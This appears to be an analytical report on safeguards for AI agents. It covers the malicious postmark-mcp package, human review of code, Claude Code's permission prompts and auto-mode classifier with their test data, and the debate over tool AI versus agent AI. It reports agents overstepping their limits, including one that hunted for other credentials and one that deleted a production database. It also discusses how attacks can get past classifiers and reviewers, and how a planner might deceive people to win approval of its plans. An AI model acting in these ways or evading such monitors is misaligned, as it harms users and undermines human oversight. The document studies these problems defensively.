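The simplest check was to find out whether Postmark had published the package. A business could have learned that it hadn't by looking for an npm link on Postmark's website or asking the company, even before the malicious version existed. Looking up the developer would not have helped, since Koi found a real name and a history of legitimate projects.

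Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and staying on it until someone decides to upgrade. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that postmark-mcp became malicious in version 1.0.16. A business that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe, but one that first installed the package on September 18 might have pinned the malicious version and kept it. The protection from pinning therefore depends on how well someone checked the version beforehand, and pinning also delays security fixes.

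A pin does not protect against code that runs during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package called mcp-server-postgres, which imitated an official MCP server for databases. Installing it immediately ran a program that sent out details such as the computer's name. A reviewer would have had to download and read the package without installing it, or install it on an isolated machine.

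Delaying updates would also have helped. OSV published its entry on postmark-mcp on September 26, nine days after the malicious version came out. A business that held every update for two weeks and then checked it against the database would have rejected this one. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it also delays urgent fixes by two weeks.

A review of each change would probably have caught the added line. A person comparing version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 would have seen a single difference, with an unfamiliar email address in it, while someone reading the whole file would have had to notice it on line 231. Version 1.0.15 had nothing wrong with it, so approving it once and then accepting automatic updates would have given no protection. The reviewer also has to compare the packages on npm, because the GitHub repository belonged to Postmark and was clean.

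This was an easy case because the developer did not try to disguise the line. A developer who expected someone to read the code carefully could have spread the change over several versions, or had the tool fetch the address from a website.

A limit on recipients would have worked only if it applied to the finished message, for example through a rule at the email service that rejects any Bcc recipient outside the company. A limit in the tool's own code is useless when an attacker writes that code. A gateway like AWS's or a CaMeL policy checks the call that the model makes, but the tool added the attacker's address after that check. Blocking the tool's access to every site except Postmark's wouldn't have helped either, because the copies went out through Postmark along with the real messages. Messages that a tool sends directly to an outside service may also bypass the company's email filter.

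Action approval would have failed for the same reason as the gateway. The person approving the email would have seen the recipient, subject and text that the model had written, all of them correct. A narrower credential would have made no difference, since the tool misused only its permission to send email, which it needed. An ordinary test, which sends a message and checks that it arrives, would have passed. A test that checked every recipient of the outgoing message would have caught the problem in version 1.0.16, and so would a later look at the email service's log.

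### More code than people can read

Checking every update to every tool adds to reviewers' workload, which is already growing. In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer ezyang notes that reviewers were scarce before language models, and that agents now require junior programmers to read far more code than before. ezyang recommends treating the model as a fast typist. The programmer decides how the code should look, makes the model justify anything odd, and corrects it along the way, so there is less unfamiliar code to read at the end.

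Steering the code from the start suits a business that has a model write its tools. But the person steering may share the misunderstandings behind the code, as Amazon's experts could have done with their labels, so a second reader is still useful. A business also can't steer the writing of a tool like postmark-mcp, which someone else has already written.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared GitHub changes written by five coding agents and found that Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. Changes by GitHub's Copilot received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each, but reviewers asked for corrections only 0.43 times per change. The study had review records for only 5.4% of one agent's changes and 51.2% of another's, so these figures may not be typical.

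A second model can do some of the reading. It can check every update as soon as it comes out, and it is good at catching textbook mistakes. Models have also found faults that people had overlooked for some time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, reported in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on model-written software, quotes him as adding that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". The review concludes that models are better at finding bugs than at telling which of their findings are real, so a model reviewer creates some work for people as well as saving it.

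In El Agente Forjador, the system that builds tools for quantum simulation, models both write and review the tools. Zhang and colleagues require every tool to stop with an explicit error instead of returning a default value, which makes faults easier for any reviewer to trace. But agents that later reuse a tool may also repair it, so the version in use can differ from the one that passed review. That may be acceptable for a simulation that scientists can rerun, but a shop would not want its refund tool to change in this way.

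Model-written tests are a weak substitute for a reviewer. *Vibe Coding* reports that such tests tend to run and pass but catch fewer faults than tests written by people.

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose a person and a model each catch half of the faults in a tool. A quarter of the faults get past both if their misses are unrelated, but if they miss the same ones, half get through, as they would with one reviewer. The experiments with short functions suggest that models are likely to miss the same faults when the code depends on unwritten knowledge. For the shop's refund tool, adding a sentence about pending refunds to the specification would help more than adding a third model.

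A stranger's code is untrusted text, and an attacker could mislead a model reviewer with a comment saying that the unfamiliar address belongs to an approved archive. A person might believe the comment too, but can ask the company whether the archive exists. A business with many tools could have a model read every update, and require a person to read any update that affects recipients, payments, credentials or the installation process. Under that rule, a person would have read the line in postmark-mcp if the model, or a simple program that searches for new addresses, had flagged it.

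## Approving each action: Claude Code's permission prompts

Approving each call wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails, but a reviewer can often see the danger in the call itself, as with the command that deleted PocketOS's database. Unusually detailed data exists on how often people stop such commands in Claude Code, because for about a year and a half it asked users by default to approve commands one at a time.

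### A request for each command

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Claude Code's original design let it read files in the folder where it started, but it needed the user's permission to edit a file, run a shell command or read anything outside that folder. Before running a command, it showed the user the command's text and waited for an answer.

Users who tired of these prompts could click "don't ask again" or write allow rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt. They could also start a session in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Of the people who used Claude Code from a terminal, 62% had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell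 command.

About half of the terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any shell command. A larger number allowed any command that starts Python or a similar language. Such a rule permits almost everything a shell does, even though it sounds limited to one program, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start a shell.

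Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an earlier approval rate of 93%.

### Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the actions a coding agent proposes are harmless. Suppose Claude Code requests approval for 1,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses those ten and another 20 that are pointless. A careless user refuses 30 at random, which on average include 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of the requests, and telling them apart requires knowing which ones each refused.

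Approving quickly can also be sensible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The participants' decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Someone who has watched Claude run the same tests 20 times learns little by studying the command again. But Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a program shouldn't assume that a user who keeps approving a kind of command wants it to run without a prompt.

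Some users who turn off the prompts still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users ran about 20% of their sessions with no approvals. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting Claude run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

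### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic cites the difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully than single actions.

They probably do. A plan is in ordinary language, covers the whole task, and comes up far less often than a permission prompt. But rejecting a plan usually means something different from refusing a command. According to Anthropic's user guide *Permission modes*, the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. A developer might choose it because the plan adds a new software library when the project already has a suitable one. That would count as a rejection even though the plan wasn't dangerous.

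The reasons people give for intervening fit this reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The most common reason, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. A wrong or overcomplicated approach had led 54% to intervene, and only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

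The 39% figure is therefore good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. To test this, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many users objected, and Anthropic reports no such test.

A plan also does not list the commands that Claude will run. The user can approve the plan and then review each edit, but the first option on the menu approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. A user who picks it may not see another permission prompt for the rest of the task.

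### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead. An action goes through the following steps.

1. The program lets Claude read files, search them and edit those in the project folder without consulting the classifier. Users can review and undo edits through version control.
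2. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results that tools return. Claude therefore can't argue the classifier into approving an action, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach it directly.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it wants to block the action, it considers the case again and reasons in writing before it decides.
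4. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives a notice and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user.

In auto mode, the program also ignores the broadest allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic built the default rules partly from a log of its own agents' misbehavior. In one case, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent must have done. The classifier should block this kind of search.

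In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls made by its employees' agents. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

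### One dangerous command per tester

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

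Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier both had to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, and the person alone 13.6%.

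The person adds so little partly because the testers did even worse on the commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands, but they refused only six. Some of the commands may have looked harmless to anyone who judged them by their text. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few especially misleading ones could account for many of the 110 that both missed.

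If each session had 50 permission prompts, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 to stop those six commands that the classifier would have let through. In ordinary use, dangerous commands are much rarer than one per session, so each extra catch would take even more prompts.

### Fatigue explains only part of the failure

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

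Approval fatigue would produce this result, but it may not be the whole explanation. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may contain more people who were never reading closely. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

The early figure matters more for anyone designing an approval step, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or regular breaks for reviewers might prevent the drop to 5%, but on these numbers the check would still usually fail.

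People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task needed.

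Each request in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Any of these differences could help explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The actions were milder than a clearly dangerous command, and whether to refuse some of them was partly a matter of taste. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

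Reducing the number of requests didn't by itself make people more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for the participant to judge, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who had judged all 18.

A third group wrote rules in advance telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask first or never act when a task involved spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, and overall they blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it suggests that an "ask first" rule protects people only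 if they are prepared to refuse.

### Objections to Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic ran the tester experiment on its own product and has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. The same announcement reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic doesn't explain who chose the dangerous commands. If those commands resembled the categories already in the classifier's rules, the classifier had an advantage.

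The testers also had little to lose. They were being paid to finish a task in an artificial project and knew nothing about the folder they were asked to delete. A developer may know that the folder contains three months of work, so developers working on their own code might refuse far more than 13.6%. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The dangerous command should also have stood out, because it was unrelated to what Claude was doing.

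Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode blocked few ordinary actions in the March test, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%, but that test used different commands and an earlier version.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. To match auto mode on these commands, developers working on their own projects would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did. The exact figure of 13.6% is much less certain than the conclusion that people's ordinary responses to permission prompts are a poor safeguard.

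Anthropic's data from real use are weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

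Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the two percentages could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in 20 of each. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 297 harmless ones with manual approval and 813 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and people doing risky work on live systems may be more likely to choose manual approval.

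Apollo Research, an outside safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. This test supports the claim that the classifier is good at spotting attacks, but not the comparison with people, because it didn't include human reviewers.

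### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in November 2026. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests didn't specify exactly what the agent was allowed to act on. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague.

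Claude proposed 24 actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. The classifier approved 13 of them and blocked 11 (46%). It also blocked 19 of the 52 allowed actions (37%), and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The checkers in two other products, Codex and Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far.

The main problem was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as allowing the agent to delete only the user's files. On the same actions, the Claude Code classifier's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from rerunning the original requests, which gave a slightly different result.) When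 the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an excessive action.

These sentences contained exactly the rules the benchmark used for grading, but real users will forget some of their rules. Still, writing a sentence about scope at the start takes less effort than judging dozens of commands later, and it helps both the agent and the classifier.

Auto mode's 89% in the tester experiment therefore applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. The classifier is much less reliable when a command is harmful only because of something the user knows and hasn't mentioned. A developer has an advantage in these cases because they may recognize a colleague's files at once, but only if they read the prompt and it shows whose files they are. Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same actions, so nobody knows how large this advantage is.

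### Willison's criticism

Willison agrees with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through.

Willison's other objection is that some attacks look like normal work. Suppose the instructions for running a software package's tests start with downloading model files using a small helper program. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The command that starts it looks like any other setup step, so it is hard to see how the classifier could recognize the attack. A person would have the same difficulty, as with postmark-mcp.

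Willison's preferred remedy is to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if something triggers them in the wrong way.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how carefully they review code and how careful they are about what an agent does on their machine. To measure the second, they listed seven kinds of action, including reading passwords, running destructive commands and using the internet, and asked how often respondents approved each one without close review.

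Of the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among everyone else, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone checks an agent's actions.

A fairly careful person can meet this definition. Someone who approves web searches without scrutiny but studies every deletion would count among the 61%. The figures for individual kinds of action were lower, ranging from 21% of respondents for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

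Other results are harder to explain as sensible sorting. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only because heavy users hear about more incidents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or stop operations, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action. These results suggest that warning people about the risks isn't enough to make them review actions closely.

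People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. By contrast, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't show whether one habit leads to the other.

The exact percentages may not hold for other developers, because the respondents weren't a random sample. The researchers recruited most of them through social media and referrals, and discarded more than half of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. The respondents also described their own behavior, and may have overstated how carefully they review code. The gap between the two kinds of review is still plausible. A reviewer can reread or test code after the agent has finished, while a permission prompt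 interrupts the developer in the middle of something else, and work stops until the developer answers.

### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans on August 14, 2026, and the company has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. But Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it described auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned their prompts off, but arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checked every action.

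Some customers follow this advice. Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, is a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. In it, Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session can change cloud systems or send requests to live services. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks Claude's code reviews before colleagues see them.

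Anthropic selected these success stories, and none of them measures how many mistakes the hand checks catch. Unlike the testers in the experiment, the people involved know the systems, have a personal stake in the outcome, and review a few chosen kinds of action instead of everything. It is reasonable to expect them to do better than 13.6%, but no published experiment has tested this.

A user can also stay in auto mode and write an "ask" rule that requires a person's approval for particular commands, such as those that publish code. Given the order of checks in Anthropic's documentation, a command that matches such a rule goes to the person instead of the classifier. Kunsman likewise loses the classifier when leaving auto mode. For the most dangerous commands, either choice replaces a check that blocked 89% in the experiment with one that blocked 13.6%, so it makes sense only if the person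 reads far more closely than the testers did.

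## Whether narrow systems can last: the argument over tool AI

Many Claude Code users tired of permission prompts and turned them off. Critics of an older proposal, tool AI, had expected people to stop reviewing an AI's actions in this way. Under the proposal, developers would build even very advanced AI only to inform people, who would decide what to do. "Tool" here means the whole AI system, not a function that an agent calls. A refund agent with one narrow tool is not a tool AI, because it sends the money itself. A tool AI for the same shop would recommend refunding 32 dollars for order 4471, give its reasons and leave the payment to a person.

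### A map program that doesn't drive

The proposal comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in every relevant way. It wanted to work out in advance how to give such a machine goals that suit humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 leading experts had checked the goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

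Karnofsky's alternative works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, using the data they already have.
2. A tool AI displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

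Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the step that chooses an action from the step that carries it out, and leave out the second. Language-model agents support his claim, since a developer could turn one into a tool AI by displaying its tool calls instead of running them. Few developers do this.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool AI that needed more data could propose how to collect it, and people could drop particular review steps as experience showed that this was safe. That makes human approval partly temporary. Teams racing for power might build agents anyway, but he thought they would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This answer leaves open whether tool AI could survive ordinary competition.

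### Plans that people can't judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued, among other things, that a planner that beats people at hard problems would have to invent its own methods, and that its plans would depend on those methods as well as on the goal people gave it. Such methods can be hard to find. Computer scientists took about 30 years to arrive at a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, although anyone can check a given solution.

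The person also has to understand the plan. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted. An explanation helps only if it covers what matters, and every action has too many effects to list. Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. An AI that doesn't know people value music may leave the loss out of its summary, and the person may approve the plan. If developers instead have the AI aim for good outcomes, a false explanation may be its best way to get a plan approved.

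In the comments, Karnofsky replied that programmers regularly solve this problem. Nobody could follow Google Maps' raw calculations, but the route display lets a driver judge the result. Yudkowsky answered that some systems would be much harder to explain, such as the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. That entry blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to inspect it, but neither gave evidence. They disagreed less about the aim than about how hard it would be to achieve. Yudkowsky also wanted people to understand parts of an advanced AI, and guessed that this might be 30% of the difficulty of building one safely.

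Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps' designers knew in advance that a route belongs on a map, whereas a general system would have to work out what to show for every new kind of problem. This is a good argument for narrow tools. The developers of a refund tool can decide once that the approver needs to see the order, the price paid and the refund amount, but nobody can decide in advance what an approver needs to see for every shell command.

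### Why competition may favor agents

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally gives advice. A computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without human input, because getting a person's advice would take too much effort or add too little. Gwern Branwen argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AI, using premises about both economics and intelligence.

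| Premise | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The faster the machine gets, the more a person holds it up | Economics | High-frequency trading |
| As the machine improves, people add less and may add mistakes | Economics | Chess with computer help |
| Customers want a result, not advice | Economics | Arriving without having to drive |
| If one side holds back, its rivals will use agents | Economics | Military drones |
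| An agent can match any tool AI by choosing only to advise | Intelligence | None needed, as it follows from the definitions |
| A system learns faster if it chooses what to learn from | Intelligence | Requesting the most informative examples |
| Acting reveals things that existing data doesn't contain | Intelligence | The Go program AlphaGo |

The first premise uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If the machine's part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose an agent works for 55 minutes and a person reviews the result for five. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it needs 5.5 minutes, and the review takes nearly half the total time. However fast the agent gets, the whole job can't become more than 12 times faster.

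Chess shows how the person's contribution can shrink. In games that allowed computer help, grandmasters first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. Gwern reports that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, even misclicks.

The gain from choosing what to learn can be large. Suppose a manager rejects every refund above some amount between 0 and 100 dollars, and a program has to find that amount to within a dollar. It might need about 100 examples if it learns from randomly chosen past refunds. If it can choose which amounts to ask about, it can halve the range each time and finish in seven questions. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). AlphaGo also gained from acting. It first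 learned to predict moves in recorded human games, then became better than any person by playing against itself.

The economic premises fit the history of coding agents well, since users turned off approval prompts and models finished more work with a shell. The intelligence premises are a weaker argument against narrow tools. Most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside training or calculation, such as which images to study or which part of an image to examine. A model can make these choices without a payment key, and AlphaGo improved by playing on a simulated board. Gwern also acknowledges that an agent matches a tool AI only if it has learned when not to act. Many agents haven't learned when not to use a tool, and most of the agents Hu and colleagues tested did worse when they had more tools.

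Some real tasks require an agent to take actions nobody listed beforehand. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that solving a problem includes finding the steps to a solution, and that a user may be unable to specify those steps in advance. A catalog's author may be unable to list them for the same reason.

Amdahl's law is an argument against human review only when work has to wait for the reviewer. Code review happens before a tool is used, so competition puts much more pressure on action approval than on code review, at least while the tools change slowly.

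A tool AI might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines an owner asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The AI can give this answer without deceiving anyone. The owner can refuse, but then has to accept a plan that the AI rates as worse.

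### Drexler's division of roles

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, proposes something between an adviser and an all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected many AI services, each with a bounded task, and some of these services would be agents. The book observes that earlier studies had typically treated advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. *The Open Agency Model*, written after large language models became widespread, applies Drexler's idea to long jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug.

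1. People state a goal, a budget and other limits, and models propose many different plans.
2. Other models criticize and compare the plans.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these evaluations.
4. Several agents carry it out in small steps, each with its own task, budget and schedule.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler has also called this kind of arrangement a role architecture. It limits the roles, not the ability of the models, so one very capable model could fill several roles. The design already allows for much of Gwern's economic case, because agents can act without people approving every action. Drexler also accepts single agents for fast, narrow tasks such as driving. A factory is different because planning, building and auditing already call for different skills, and Drexler thinks the drawbacks of merging them into one opaque system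 would outweigh the savings.

Peter McCluskey, in *Agenty AGI* (2022), explains why such a system might lose little ability. In Drexler's sense, software is more of an agent when its goals cover more subjects and longer periods, regardless of how much knowledge it contains. A model can contain a great deal of medical knowledge while its only goal is to find faults in one trial plan.

Opponents object that one of the roles, probably planning, will need so much general ability that it will raise the whole safety problem again. Drexler doesn't rely on weak models to prevent this. Separating the roles does help, because a planner that can't carry out its own plan has to write it down for others, and critic models and people can then inspect it. But this protects people only if the reviewers can tell a bad plan from a good one.

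### What the people have to do

Drexler's design requires fewer human decisions than action approval does, but each decision is harder. People have to state every important limit, know enough to compare the plans, avoid choosing a plan just because it is well presented, and stop the work if early results are bad. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, which discourages secrecy but brings back Yudkowsky's problem. If people keep choosing the plans with the best explanations, some of those plans will be persuasive but wrong, and some sound plans will be rejected because nobody can explain why they work.

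When a reviewer can't judge a plan by reading it, carrying it out in small steps and checking the results helps. For example, people who can't tell from a DNA sequence whether a protein will work can make a small amount and test it in a laboratory. This approach helps much less if the first serious failure is irreversible, or if the harm appears only after many steps that each looked fine.

Otherwise the reviewer has to rely on the models that criticize the plans. These models may miss the same faults, as reviewers of a tool's code can, and even a small overlap matters. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that 5% of faults are of a kind that none of them can recognize, and that their other misses are unrelated. Each critic still misses 10%, but about 5% of faults get past all three,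 50 times as many as before. Adding more critics of the same sort would barely reduce that share.

Drexler's proposal therefore needs independent critics. Giving one model three different prompts is unlikely to achieve that, and even models from different families missed the same kinds of faults in the experiments with short functions. A commenter on the proposal suggested querying 10 to 20 models and looking for disagreement. This would catch a mistake that one model makes alone, but not one that all the models share.

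In the same discussion, a critic objected that an organization with people making its decisions would be too slow to stop a hostile AI and too expensive for many jobs. The reader who had suggested querying many models replied that software could check plans against people's preferences without asking them, though the extra models would multiply the hardware cost. The critic, who had assumed that real people would make each decision, dropped the objection. Drexler didn't take part in this exchange, and replacing people with software removes much of what the design was meant to preserve. Software that predicts people's choices is faster than they are, but if it gets their preferences wrong, it may approve every plan with the same fault.

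### When someone builds the agent anyway

Drexler and Gwern draw different lessons from language models. Drexler stresses that these models became highly capable without goals of their own and that they produce plans when asked. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Until then, the idea that a tool AI might develop dangerous plans internally had seemed mostly theoretical to Gwern.

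Drexler grants that language models can act out characters with goals. A model can be useful without being an agent, but a developer can easily make it one, so calling it a tool gives a reviewer little assurance.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* also argues that other people could probably use the methods behind safe AI systems to build dangerous agents. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the 2019 report, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a dangerous general agent, and hopes that by then people will have AI services good enough to detect and contain it. This is more modest than claiming that narrow systems will make agents unnecessary, and it requires the services to be ready in time.

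Military competition is the hardest case for Drexler's position. *Drexler on AI Risk* describes it as especially risky because each side has a strong incentive to get ahead. An army that expects its enemy to act faster has little reason to wait for a committee to compare plans. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers discussed autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards, despite earlier assurances that a person would be involved in the decision.

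Drexler's recent work puts more weight on institutions. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, summarizes one essay as being about which institutions people need to direct AI. Institutions can change the economics, and Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of hacking may slow the spread of agents. A shop could keep Stripe's default approval step for agents' refunds even if its competitors use faster agents, because an hour's delay matters little to most refunds and a mistake costs money. A trading firm that loses money with every millisecond of delay would not have the same reason to keep an approval step.
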